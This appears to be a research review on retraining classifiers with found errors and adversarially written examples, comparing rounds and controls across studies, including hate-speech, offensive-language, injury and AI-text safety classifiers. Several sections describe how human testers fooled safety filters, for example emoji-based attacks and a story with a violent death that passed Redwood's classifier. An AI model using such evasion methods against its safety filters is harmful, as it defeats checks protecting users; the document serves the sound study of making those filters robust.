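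When some labels are wrong, AdaBoost puts more and more weight on examples it should ignore. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) explains this through the penalty AdaBoost assigns to each example, which grows exponentially with the margin by which the vote favours the wrong side. The penalty in LogitBoost, a related method, grows roughly in proportion to that margin. At a margin of 5, the penalty is about 148 in AdaBoost and 5 in LogitBoost. LogitBoost is therefore more robust, but not immune. Long and Servedio proved that random label noise can mislead any boosting method with a convex penalty, meaning one in which an example's influence never weakens as the vote moves further from its label. According to a summary quoted in *What killed the Convex Booster ?* (2022), there are datasets on which any amount of such noise can reduce these methods to random guessing. *Non-Convex Boosting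 Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experiments that favour BrownBoost, which uses a non-convex penalty. A team that collects errors by hand can protect itself more simply by having other people check each error's label before it enters the training data.

### Simulations on images and sentences

The proof of the stall concerns a worst case, so Shirali and colleagues ran simulations to test whether ordinary training leads to anything similar. They used CIFAR-10, which contains small colour images in ten categories, and SNLI, which contains sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. To make zero error possible, they trained a base classifier and kept only the examples it got right. They then trained new classifiers of the same design in rounds, giving more weight to misclassified examples instead of paying annotators to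 find them.

The whole process was repeated 100 times for the images and 50 times for the sentences, with different random starting points. In both cases, the error rate of the majority vote levelled off above zero, although a classifier with no errors existed.

They then checked whether forgetting was responsible. For each run, they took the examples that two classifiers both got wrong and computed how many of these the majority vote also got wrong. In the theoretical worst case, the vote gets all of them wrong. On the images, this score after about four rounds correlated with the error rate after 25 rounds (r = 0.46). On the sentences, a similar early score correlated with the final error rate (r = 0.68). On both tasks, the vote's early error rate predicted its final error rate poorly. This seems to conflict with their conclusion, based on the steady spread of results across runs, that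 good runs stay good and bad runs stay bad.

The simulations don't measure improvement on new examples, because the classifiers trained on reweighted versions of the same examples used to compute the error rate. The classifiers were also tiny by current standards, with 40,000 adjustable parameters for the images and 120,000 for the sentences. A large network can often fit every example in a collection of this size, which would bring ε on the training data close to zero without showing how well the network handles other inputs.

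### Where real projects depart from the model

The theorems apply to new inputs because they assume that annotators search the whole population afresh in each round and find every kind of error. If developers keep returning to a fixed development set, errors outside it never enter the mixture, and the guarantees cover only that set. Human annotators also miss some errors. If they never notice a kind of error that affects 3% of inputs and is missing from the starting data, even a perfect learner can repeat it in every round, and the vote will then be wrong on that 3%.

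The model also assumes unlimited data, whereas a real team might collect 100 errors in a round. A kind of error that makes up 1% of the total then has a 37% chance of not appearing, and if it does appear, the learner has perhaps one example of it. Finally, ε is constant in the model, although the mixture may become harder to learn as it fills up with hard cases.

Shirali and colleagues point out that their generous assumptions strengthen their negative results, because if progress can stall with ideal annotators, it can also stall with real ones. But the positive results may not hold when those assumptions fail, so a team cannot conclude from the theory that three rounds will be enough or that a fourth would be wasted.

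### What happened round by round in recent projects

Published scores for each round of a recent loop are therefore a useful check on the mathematical model, although the loop differs from it in important ways. In *LUCID*, Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026) used the language model GPT-5-mini to judge whether individual steps in mathematical solutions were sound. A program compared its ratings with human labels on 1,000 steps, wrote a short summary of where it was too strict or too lenient, and added this to the prompt. GPT-5-mini then rated 1,000 other steps. The first round raised accuracy on these from 79.0% to 84.3%, which was 5.3 of the 6.3 points gained overall. The second raised it to 85.3%, and a third added nothing.

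The model improved on steps that had played no part in the diagnosis, but mainly by becoming less strict. Human labellers had judged 91.6% of the steps sound, so a program that called every step sound would have beaten the corrected model. In the main single-pass run, correction reduced the number of sound steps the model rejected from 144 to 76, while it caught 17 of the 84 unsound steps, compared with 18 before. On a sample with equal numbers of sound and unsound steps, accuracy rose only from 57.1% to 58.3%. Telling the model only its overall rate of strictness worked about as well as giving it the full summary, and such a simple correction leaves little for a second pass to improve.

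Murugaboopathy and colleagues also tested what kind of errors the method could correct. When they replaced the model's own errors with random ones, accuracy hardly changed, because there was no pattern to describe. When they flipped 10% of the human labels used for the diagnosis, the gain fell from 5.5 points to 2.6. The loop passes on only summary figures, not individual examples, so the wrong labels weakened the correction but did not dominate it.

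In a separate experiment, the researchers corrected the ratings with a statistical model instead of a prompt and fed the corrected ratings back in for further rounds. They then measured the error in statistical estimates based on these ratings. With 1,000 or 10,000 human labels, the first round achieved more than 99% of the total reduction in error. With 200 labels, the later rounds made the estimates slightly worse. Their explanation is that a well-fitted first round has already used the information in the labels, so repeating the procedure on the same labels adds none.

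Two other projects lost accuracy in later rounds. *CellMaster* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model system that identifies cell types from gene activity. The system labels groups of similar cells and revises those labels over several iterations, without access to the reference labels. On 28 groups of liver cells, with half a point for a partly correct label, its score rose from 0.179 in the first iteration to 0.446 in the second and 0.607 by the fourth. It fell to 0.482 in the fifth, a loss equal to three and a half correctly labeled groups.

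The cause was a series of regressions. Once every group had a label, the system went back to groups it had already solved and made new lists of the genes it used to tell cell types apart. One new list left out a gene that marks immature liver cells, and the system relabelled a group of those cells as mature. In repeated runs on three datasets, accuracy usually peaked within three to five iterations and then levelled off or declined.

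Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Evolution*, found a similar peak in the accuracy of a detector of fake news on Twitter. Their loop combines a small language model with a large one. When both give a post the same label and the small model is confident, the post joins the small model's training data under that label. People label some of the posts the small model is least certain about. Over five rounds, the small model's accuracy was 80.2%, 84.0%, 88.1%, 86.7% and 86.1%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to wrong labels among the late additions. This is plausible because the easy posts enter first and the doubtful ones last, but the last two rounds added only 233 posts to a pool of 6,459. The training posts also came from the same pool as the test posts, so these scores don't show how the detector would do on a fresh test set.

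Both teams chose three rounds as their standard setting. The theory also uses three rounds, but the match is a coincidence, because the theory takes a vote among the classifiers from successive rounds and neither system does. A team that stops at the round with the highest score still needs a fresh test set to confirm the result.

The source of the labels may explain why these two loops declined and LUCID only levelled off. LUCID compares the model's ratings with human labels. The fake-news detector learns largely from labels that its two models produced, and CellMaster in automatic mode relies only on its own earlier output. In both, a mistake in one round can become evidence in the next. Three projects on different tasks can't confirm this explanation, but Wang and colleagues tested the effect of outside information directly. CellMaster's score was on average 0.115 higher when an expert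 could add up to three one-sentence comments in each iteration than when it received no feedback.

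## Controlled experiments that compare found errors with ordinary examples

Each round of correction adds training data, so comparing a classifier's scores across rounds can't show whether it improved because of the found errors or because it had more data. The main experiments that control for this, by training another classifier on the same number of ordinary examples, date from 2019 to 2021. Their models are now far out of date, and their results seem at first to conflict.

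All of these experiments used adversarial data collection. A worker writes an input, states the correct label, and immediately sees how a live model classifies it. If the model gets it wrong, the worker usually earns a point or a bonus. In the more careful projects, other people check the label before the example enters the training data.

Examples written to fool a model differ from ordinary ones in more than difficulty. Paid writers, not users, produce them, and writers who can see the model's answers soon learn to avoid subjects it handles well. A fair control group therefore consists of people who write examples for the same task under nearly the same instructions, but without a model to fool.

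### Three rounds against an offensive-language detector

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) trained a detector of offensive messages on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The detector was based on BERT, a language model from 2018. Workers then tried to write offensive messages that the detector would classify as safe. In each of three rounds, the researchers collected 1,000 such messages and then retrained the detector. From the second round on, a message had to be classified as safe by both the original detector and the latest one. For the control, workers wrote another 3,000 offensive messages without trying to fool a detector. The researchers added nine harmless chat messages for every offensive one in both collections.

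They measured performance with the F1 score for offensive messages, which runs from 0 to 100. It combines precision (the share of flagged messages that are offensive) with recall (the share of offensive messages that the detector flags).

| Test messages | Original detector | With ordinary offensive messages added | With found errors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
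| Offensive messages written without a model | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Offensive messages written to fool the detector | 0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |

The original detector scored zero because that test set contained only messages it had misclassified. On messages written without a model, training on the found errors raised the score by 15.6 points, which would look like a success if only the old and new detectors were compared. But training on ordinary messages raised it by 19.9 points. The found errors helped more only on messages that people had written to get past a detector, where they led by almost 26 points.

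Training on the found errors also made the detector flag more comments as offensive. On the Wikipedia comments, recall rose from 81.5% to 86.1%, but precision fell from 85.3% to 71.4%. For every 100 offensive comments, the detector caught about 5 more than before and raised about 20 more false alarms. Training on ordinary messages instead hardly changed recall or precision.

The corrections carried over to some attacks that the detector had not seen. After training on the first round's errors alone, it scored 32.1 on the third round's messages, while the detector given all 3,000 ordinary messages scored 13.7. Workers' average score also fell, from 4.56 out of 5 in the first round to 1.6 in the third. But their average against the latest detector went back up to 2.89 when Dinan and colleagues let them write replies within a conversation, where a harmless sentence can become an insult.

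### One round with random assignment

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, ran a much larger study and randomly assigned its 741 question writers to groups. The models had to answer a question by marking the right words in a short passage. This task, called answer extraction, is not strictly classification because it has no fixed set of categories, but it allows the same comparison between found errors and ordinary examples.

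One group of writers tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool a similar model called ELECTRA, and a control group wrote questions with no model to fool. All three groups saw the same Wikipedia passages, wrote five questions about each, and earned 75 cents per passage. The first two groups earned another 15 cents for every question that fooled the model. The project took seven months, cost about $50,000, and produced about 50,000 questions per group.

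The researchers then built training sets of 11,330 questions each, with the same number of questions about each passage in every set. If two of the five questions about a passage had fooled BERT, the "fooled" set received those two. The "random" set received two chosen at random from the same five, whether or not they had fooled BERT. The ordinary set received two questions that the control group had written about the passage. This design let Kaushik and colleagues separate the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of succeeding.

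The main measure was exact match, the percentage of questions for which a model marks exactly the reference answer. On three sets of questions that other researchers had collected by fooling models, RoBERTa (a later relative of BERT) scored 9.1, 9.3 and 6.2 points higher after training on the fooled set than on the ordinary set. On 12 outside datasets with other texts and question styles, training on the ordinary set usually worked better. BERT did significantly better with it on nine of the 12, and by more than 10 points on six. The exception was DROP, a dataset with many questions that require arithmetic, on which RoBERTa scored 34.1% with the fooled set and 24.4% with the ordinary set. DROP was also collected by having people write questions that models got wrong.

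Developers seldom throw away their old training data, so the effect of adding new questions to it matters more. The study tested this with the models' original 23,100 training questions. The outside scores below are plain averages over the 12 datasets.

| Training data (exact match, %) | BERT, outside datasets | RoBERTa, outside datasets | RoBERTa, questions written to fool RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
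| Original questions only | 20.2 | 46.6 | 15.7 |
| Plus questions that fooled BERT | 29.3 | 42.2 | 25.2 |
| Plus random questions from the same writers | 33.6 | 47.0 | 24.6 |
| Plus ordinary questions | 35.4 | 47.7 | 16.1 |

The BERT column shows something close to a single round of error correction, because the added questions were BERT's own errors. Adding them raised BERT's average on outside data by 9 points, while adding an equal number of ordinary questions raised it by 15. For RoBERTa, which started out better, adding BERT's errors lowered the average on outside data by more than 4 points.

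Even on fresh questions that had fooled the original BERT, retraining with ordinary data gave most of the gain that retraining with other fooling questions did. The fooling questions raised BERT's score from zero to 39.9%, and the ordinary data raised it to 33.4%. Part of both gains is regression to the mean, since a version of BERT trained on only half of the original data, with no new questions, got 8.4% of the test questions right.

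Training on the random questions from the adversarial writers worked nearly as well as training on ordinary questions for the outside datasets, and nearly as well as training on the fooled set for the adversarial questions. Keeping only the successful attacks therefore greatly lowered performance on the outside datasets and raised it very little on the adversarial questions. This is likely because it distorts the mix of questions. In the validation data, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 of the random ones and only 50 of those that had fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so questions about dates rarely fooled it, and a model trained only on the fooled set has few of them to learn from.

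The study used equal numbers of adversarial and ordinary questions, but the adversarial ones took more effort to write. Writers had to produce about 50,000 questions to get the ones that fooled the model, so with equal effort the control model could have trained on several times as many questions as it did. That would probably have strengthened the case for ordinary questions.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

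Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that one round was too few, so they ran 20. Their task, deciding whether a sentence follows from a passage, is classification in the strict sense. To keep so many rounds affordable, they used only ten passages from old scientific, biographical, historical and narrative books.

The experiment had three arms. In the ordinary arm, workers wrote sentences without a model. In the fixed-model arm, they tried to fool the same version of RoBERTa in every round. In the updated-model arm, they tried to fool a version that the researchers retrained after each round on all the sentences collected in that arm so far. Workers wrote 550 sentences per round in each arm, for a total of 11,000 per arm. At least three other workers checked each sentence's label, and the researchers dropped sentences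 on which the checkers disagreed too much. This left 7,684 sentences in the ordinary arm, 7,102 in the fixed-model arm and 6,911 in the updated-model arm.

For the test, three of the researchers and five outside specialists wrote 1,000 new examples about the same ten passages, without a model to fool. The researchers removed 21 of these because too few crowd workers agreed with the intended label. On the rest, individual workers were right 93.2% of the time.

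Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds. Accuracy in the ordinary arm then levelled off, while the adversarial arms kept improving well beyond the three rounds that the theory of repeated correction covers. After 20 rounds, the updated-model arm made 26% fewer errors than the ordinary arm. The best model reached 84.4% accuracy, which implies roughly 79% for ordinary data. The fixed-model arm finished between the two, and all three differences were statistically significant.

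To check whether the data would also help a different model, Wallace and colleagues trained ALBERT XXLarge-v2, which had played no part in the collection, separately on each arm's sentences. Its accuracy, apparently on the same expert test set, rose from 69.1% before this training to 83.1% with the ordinary data, 84.6% with the fixed-model data and 85.8% with the updated-model data. The arms ranked in the same order as before, but the updated-model arm's advantage over the ordinary arm shrank to 16% fewer errors. The ordinary data alone raised ALBERT's accuracy by 14.0 points, compared with 16.7 points for the updated-model data.

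To find out why the adversarial data had done better, the researchers compared equal-sized samples of 6,911 sentences from each arm.

| | Ordinary | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different two-word sequences | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Average similarity to the most similar other sentence | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Labels a model can guess without the passage | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
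| Sentences that follow from the passage, among those that repeat most of its words | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |

The last two rows measure artifacts, which are accidental clues to the label. If a model can guess three quarters of the labels without reading the passage, it can score well in training without learning to compare the sentence with the passage. These clues were weaker in both adversarial arms. The updated-model arm also had the most varied sentences, and it was the only arm in which grammar became more complex from round to round. These differences fit the result, but most are small, and the experiment didn't vary diversity or artifacts separately, so the analysis can't show which property, if any, produced the gain.

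### Why the results conflict

The number of rounds explains part of the conflict. Kaushik and colleagues stopped after one round, and ordinary data was also ahead after one round of the 20-round experiment. But the fixed-model arm, whose workers faced the same model throughout, also overtook the ordinary arm, so updating the model increased the advantage of adversarial data but was not necessary for it. The total amount of data does not explain the conflict, because the single round of question writing produced 11,330 training examples, more than any arm of the longer experiment.

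The experiments differed far more in the number of examples per passage. The 11,330 questions covered 3,412 passages, an average of about three per passage, while Wallace and colleagues ended up with around 700 sentences per passage. By then, writers without a model have probably run out of obvious things to say, so further ordinary sentences repeat what the classifier has already learned. Writers working against a model have to try something new, because the model already gets the obvious sentences right. With three questions per passage, writers without a model are still far from running out. If this is correct, found errors become worth collecting once more ordinary data stops helping. This remains a conjecture, because none of these studies varied only the number of examples per passage.

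The choice of test set matters at least as much. The expert examples covered the same ten passages as the training data and were meant to be challenging. On two test sets with other texts, the models from all three arms did about as well as the model they had started from. The long experiment therefore showed that models learned more about those ten passages from adversarial data, but not that they improved in general. The updated-model arm also did best on a second test in the same study, which pooled validation sentences from the three arms, but about two thirds of those sentences came from people trying to fool a model.

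On this reading, the three studies largely agree that found errors and ordinary examples each help most on inputs that resemble them. The offensive-language experiment showed both effects with the same pair of detectors. A safety classifier receives both kinds of input, since most users write normally and a few try to get around the filter. Which data is better therefore depends on how often each kind of input occurs and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

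Found errors cost more than ordinary examples in all three designs. Wallace and colleagues estimate that an adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, because workers took longer to write and check it. They still consider adversarial data the better purchase over many rounds, because accuracy with ordinary data had levelled off and doubling the amount would have added little. During the first four rounds, however, adversarial data was more expensive and less useful than ordinary data.

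### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In more recent experiments, a program usually generates the additional examples, which makes it easier to compare equal numbers of found errors and ordinary examples. Most of these experiments still train small models. The closest comparison that uses a large language model as the classifier is by Cui and colleagues. In it, a prompt with 20 random examples did as well on average as prompts revised from errors.

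The clearest recent result in favour of found errors comes from a detector of AI-written text. In *PeerReveal*, Li, Duarte and Li (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish scientific peer reviews written by a person, written by a person and then rewritten by AI, and written entirely by AI. After training it on 36,152 reviews, they added 8,464 that a language model had written with feedback from several detectors, so that the reviews were hard to classify but still passed quality checks. For the control, the same language model wrote the same number of reviews without that feedback.

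The measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three categories. The classifier started at 71.0. Adding ordinary reviews raised this to 72.4, and adding adversarial ones raised it to 81.2, averaged over three training runs, so having more ordinary data accounted for very little of the gain.

However, that test set favours adversarial training, because Li and colleagues built it by searching for ways to produce reviews that are hard for detectors to classify. On two test sets from other research groups, the adversarial reviews helped much less, and they did not help every classifier. The table lists the change in macro-F1 from adding adversarial reviews to the training data.

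| Classifier | Li and colleagues' test set | First outside test set | Second outside test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| PeerReveal | +11.9 | +4.9 | +2.3 |
| RoBERTa | +14.0 | −0.1 | +5.0 |
| SEM-Detect, an earlier review detector | +4.7 | −2.3 | −1.4 |

The control trained on ordinary examples has published scores only on the researchers' own test set, so the gains on outside data could be due more to the extra training data than the main result suggests. There is some evidence that the gains transfer to new systems. After adversarial training, PeerReveal recognized all ten reviews from Google's Deep Review, a reviewing system not used in its training, up from four before. But at a setting that wrongly flags 5% of human reviews, the retrained classifier still missed 49% of new reviews from the language model that had supplied the adversarial examples, down from 96%.

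*Learning What to Fail On* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) also reports a large advantage for found errors, but with a weaker comparison. The team retrained a RoBERTa model that judges how two sentences relate, mixing its original data with new examples from a pool of about 6,000 checked failures per generation method. The model reached 92.6% on one standard test and 72.0% on a harder one with more varied texts. A version trained on about 685,000 untargeted synthetic examples reached 89.4% and 57.6%. A different language model wrote each set of examples, and only the targeted version had the original data mixed in, so these figures can't isolate the effect of choosing failures.

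A recent experiment found no benefit from choosing extra training images to target a model's weaknesses. In *Concentration, Not Uncertainty*, Dobhal and Singh (2026) trained models to outline camouflaged animals, an image segmentation task in which the model labels every pixel instead of the whole picture. They sorted real photographs into 75 groups, found the groups on which a model was least certain, and added 1,000 synthetic images that mostly resembled those groups. For the control model, they added 1,000 synthetic images drawn at random.

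On a scale from 0 to 1, where their models scored about 0.70, targeting led by only 0.0024 over eight training runs per arm. They counted a difference as real only if it was at least 0.0069. Because uncertainty is an imperfect guide to error, they also distributed the images according to each group's true error on the test set, which a real team could not know. The lead over random images was then 0.0008, again within the noise. The setup could detect a difference of about 0.02 from a method they expected to be worse, but it could have missed a much smaller benefit.

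Dobhal and Singh also identified a flaw in using random sets as the control. Targeted sets focus on weak spots, but they also concentrate on a few kinds of example. To separate the two effects, they built sets that were equally concentrated but targeted the wrong groups. A program that could distinguish targeted sets from random ones did just as well with these misdirected sets, so it was detecting the concentration rather than the targeting. The earlier language studies had no such control, so some of the harm from the questions that fooled BERT may have come from their narrow range. An equally narrow set of easy questions might have done similar damage.

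The lessons a team draws from errors may matter more than whether it uses the errors at all. Song, Razdan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Generalization Patterns*, compared three ways of generating the same amount of extra training data for Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. One method reworded existing examples without looking at errors. Another wrote new examples from individual mistakes on the training data. Their own method also grouped mistakes on separate validation data into patterns, described each pattern in words, and generated examples to address it. The tasks were mainly answering questions and solving maths problems.

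With 1,000 original training examples, the average relative improvement over training without extra data was 20.4% for rewording, 22.8% for individual mistakes and 32.0% for patterns. These averages are high mainly because of one task, HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test with four options. The model scored 24.2% on it without extra data, which is no better than guessing, and all three methods roughly doubled that score. On the other three tasks, rewording and individual mistakes made the model slightly worse on average, by 1.7% and 1.5%, while patterns improved it by 5.4%.

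Repairing individual mistakes was no better than ignoring them on those three tasks, and only the more general diagnosis helped. Most of the test sets had about 500 examples, so differences of 2 or 3 points on a single task could be chance. The advantage of diagnosing patterns is more credible because it gave the best results on all four tasks, and also the best average when Song and colleagues repeated the comparison with 600 and 300 training examples.

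## Safety classifiers retrained over several rounds

Most developers who retrain a safety classifier on its errors have no control group and publish only a score for each version. These scores can show whether later versions do better on new examples, which kinds of example improved, and whether errors fixed early stayed fixed. They can't show whether training on ordinary examples would have helped more. For Dinan and colleagues it did, except against deliberate attacks. Developers also usually change the instructions, the testers or the training method between rounds, and the scores then can't isolate the effect of an extra round.

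### Four rounds on hate speech

In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) retrained a hate speech classifier over four rounds. Model 1 was a version of RoBERTa trained on 468,928 texts from 11 existing datasets. Twenty trained annotators wrote hateful and harmless texts to fool it. Other annotators checked the labels, and experts settled disputes. After about 10,000 texts, the researchers trained Model 2 on the old and new data, and the annotators then tried to fool Model 2.

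The annotators' instructions changed each round. In round 1, they used their own ideas. In round 2, they received a list of known weak points. From round 3, they took inspiration from real hateful posts, and in round 4 each annotator also focused on one target group. From round 2 onward, half the texts were minimal rewrites that turned a hateful text into a harmless one or the reverse.

| Round | Texts that fooled the current model | Harmless texts it flagged | Hateful texts it missed |
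|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.7% | 64.6% | 49.2% |
| 2 | 34.3% | 38.9% | 29.7% |
| 3 | 27.8% | 20.5% | 35.1% |
| 4 | 27.7% | 23.7% | 31.7% |

(The paper's running text swaps the two round 1 figures for harmless and hateful texts, but only the order shown here fits the overall rate.)

The overall error rate halved, but after round 2 the whole improvement came from fewer false alarms. The share of hateful texts the classifier missed was slightly higher in rounds 3 and 4 than in round 2. One reason is that annotators wrote more implicit abuse, which is harder to detect. But the share missed hardly changed even for open insults, the most common kind of hate in the data. It was 28.7% in round 2, 29.2% in round 3 and 26.9% in round 4.

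### What carried over to later rounds

Vidgen and colleagues set aside a tenth of each round's texts for testing, so all the models can be compared on the same texts. The scores are macro-F1, averaged over five training runs.

| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Round 4 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1: existing datasets | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| Model 2: plus round 1 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
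| Model 3: plus round 2 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| Model 4: plus round 3 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |
| Round 1 only | 92.2 | 62.9 | 47.7 | 52.4 |
| Round 2 only | 80.7 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.9 |

Training on round 1 raised the score on other round 1 texts by 45 points. It raised the round 2 score by 12 points, lowered the round 3 score by 3 and left the round 4 score unchanged. A team that tested only on held-out texts from the same round would have thought the classifier was nearly finished. The model trained only on round 1 was similarly narrow, scoring 92 on its own round and 48 on round 3.

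The round 2 data were much more useful. They raised the scores on rounds 3 and 4 by 14 points each, although annotators wrote the texts in those rounds later and under different instructions. This is good evidence that error-driven training can improve a classifier on new examples, at least those written by people trying to fool it. A model trained on only the round 2 data, about 8,000 texts, did as well on rounds 3 and 4 as the full models.

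The scores then stopped improving. Adding the round 3 data changed each score by about 1 point, roughly as much as scores vary between training runs. In a separate comparison that gave every text equal weight, adding the round 4 data lowered the score on the round 4 test set from 73.9 to 72.9.

The rewrites may explain why round 2 helped so much more than round 1. If the training data contain a hateful sentence and a harmless near-copy that mentions the same group, the classifier can't tell them apart by the group's name. But round 2 also introduced the list of weak points and had equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, whereas 65% of round 1 was hateful. Vidgen and colleagues did not test these changes separately.

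### Holding out the people who write the examples

In round 2, Vidgen and colleagues noticed that scores were high when the same annotators had written the training and test texts, and fell substantially when the researchers held out some annotators' work. A classifier can learn one person's favourite phrases and subjects, which makes that person's other texts easier to classify. From then on, about half of each test set came from annotators (between one and four per round) who had written none of the training texts.

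The paper's validation sets contain only texts by familiar annotators, so comparing them with the test sets gives some idea of the size of the effect. On round 1 texts, Model 2 scored 95.4 on the validation set and 90.2 on the test set. The test texts were not harder in general, since Model 1, which had seen none of the annotators' work, scored 3.4 points higher on them than on the validation texts. In round 2, Model 3 had a larger gap of 7.9 points, but Model 1 also had a gap of 6.6 points. Most of Model 3's gap may therefore be due simply to the held-out annotators writing harder texts.

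Developers of commercial filters have a similar problem when many of their errors come from one source. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a filter for AI agents. Its developers divide the examples into pools before making any revisions, keeping near-duplicates, related conversations and variants from the same attack campaign together. They use one pool to find improvements and the others to decide whether to accept them. If variants of one attack were on both sides of this split, a repair for that attack would look like general progress.

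### HateCheck as an outside test

Vidgen and colleagues tested on a set of short texts from outside the project, *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), which was designed to reveal specific weaknesses. Its 3,728 texts are divided into 29 tests, which its designers chose by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen tests cover hateful texts, such as direct threats. The other 11 cover harmless texts that resemble hate, such as a reply that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it.

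Model 1 classified 60% of these texts correctly, and Model 4 classified 95% correctly. Model 4 was about equally accurate on hateful texts (95%) and harmless ones (93%). Perspective, a commercial classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, classified 77% of all the texts correctly but only 48% of the harmless ones.

The improvement was not steady. Model 2 was right on 91% of the hateful texts but only 67% of the harmless ones, where it did worse than Model 1. A likely reason is that its new training texts were mostly hateful and the researchers gave each one five times the normal weight. In practice, Model 2 would block more posts from people who discuss or oppose hate speech.

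HateCheck was not fully independent of the training data. Two researchers, Vidgen and Waseem, worked on both projects, and both drew on known weaknesses of classifiers from the research literature. The list annotators received in round 2 included quoted hate, negated statements and abuse aimed at objects, all of which HateCheck also tests. Some annotators had also reused one sentence pattern with different group names, much as HateCheck's designers generated most of their texts. Vidgen and colleagues banned this practice after round 2.

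They found 21 texts that appear in both collections, ignoring capitals and punctuation. That is about 0.6% of HateCheck, so copied texts can't account for a rise of 35 points. The shared list of weaknesses is a more serious problem, because it means the annotators were partly preparing the classifier for this test. The rise shows that the classifier learned to handle these weaknesses, but it probably overstates the improvement on kinds of text that nobody had listed.

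HateCheck's texts are also simple, averaging about nine words. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result shows only that a particular weakness is absent, and they recommend testing on real posts as well. Vidgen and colleagues give no scores for ordinary posts, so it is unclear how often Model 4 would flag harmless ones.

### How long it takes to find a failure

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that aimed to make failures extremely rare. A language model continued a story by one sentence, and a classifier rejected the sentence if it described a character being injured. The project treated a missed injury as a catastrophe. A false alarm mattered little, because the model could write another sentence.

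The researchers trained a first classifier on 166,210 labelled story excerpts and then collected failures in three rounds. In the first round, contractors wrote 1,492 training examples by hand. In the second, a language model reworded earlier failures to produce 12,514 more. In the third, contractors wrote 4,904 examples with an editing tool that suggested changes. Each time, the researchers removed as many ordinary excerpts as they added new examples, so every classifier trained on the same number. The first classifier therefore serves as a control with ordinary data. Projects of this kind rarely have one. It controls for the number of examples but not for the work of producing them, which was far greater for the failures.

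To measure progress, Ziegler and colleagues recorded how long contractors needed to find a new failure. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| | First classifier | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the editing tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

So failures took about twice as long to find. The examples that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, so most of its remaining failures came from weaknesses the earlier classifiers already had, not from the retraining.

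Performance on ordinary stories hardly changed. The researchers collected 100,033 new excerpts, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The first and final classifiers each missed two of these injuries. The false-alarm rate was 25.5% at first, rose to 27.8% after the second round and ended at 24.5%. These rates are high because the researchers rejected any sentence with more than about a 0.2% estimated chance of injury. A filter that blocked a quarter of harmless messages would be impractical for a chatbot.

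The test was large enough to detect a change in false alarms but far too small to detect a change in misses. Two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true rate from 0.01% to 0.3%. If the retraining had halved the miss rate, the expected number of misses would have fallen from two to one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Redwood Research later acknowledged in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the retraining had not reduced the failure rate on random examples and that the first announcement was too positive. The team suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising telltale signs of the contractors' examples. Many contractors had found a simple tactic and repeated it, and the researchers had updated the classifier only once while collecting the last set. The researchers had also asked for examples with the lowest possible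 score, which led contractors to write borderline injuries. After publication, one of the researchers took about 40 minutes to write an example with an unmistakable, violent death that the final classifier accepted.

### What "harder to fool" measures

The share of attempts that fool a classifier depends on the people making the attempts as well as on the classifier. Vidgen and colleagues argue that the fall in this share from 54.7% to 27.7% understates the improvement, because their annotators became more skilled over time. However, ten of the 20 annotators joined only for the last four weeks, and beginners may fool a classifier less often. The published rates also seem to include the rewrites, since the overall average of 36.6% is correct only if they are included. Annotators wrote these without seeing the model's answers, so from round 2 onward half the texts came from a different procedure.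 We can't tell from the rates alone how much of the fall these changes caused.

Comparing models on a fixed set of texts avoids the problem of changing testers. Model 4 scored higher than Model 1 on all four of Vidgen and colleagues' test sets, so the classifier improved. The gain was 47 points on round 1, 24 on round 2, 10 on round 3 and 15 on round 4. It varied partly because annotators wrote each round's texts to exploit the weaknesses of a particular model. This exaggerates the gain on round 1, where that model was Model 1, and reduces it on round 4, where it was Model 4.

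The share of texts that fool a model can change quickly when testers try something new. In *Hatemoji*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) later ran three more rounds in which every text had to contain an emoji, using a different model trained on the data from the first four rounds. The share rose by 35 points to over 60%, higher than in the first round. The earlier data contained few emoji, so four rounds of correction had done little to prepare the model for them.

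One round of retraining with about 2,000 new texts then cut the rate by 24 points, and the next round cut it by only 1. On held-out emoji texts, the F1 score rose from 0.49 to 0.77 after the first retraining and did not improve after that. The score on texts without emoji barely changed, going from 0.85 to 0.84. As in the earlier rounds, the first good set of examples of a new kind brought most of the gain.

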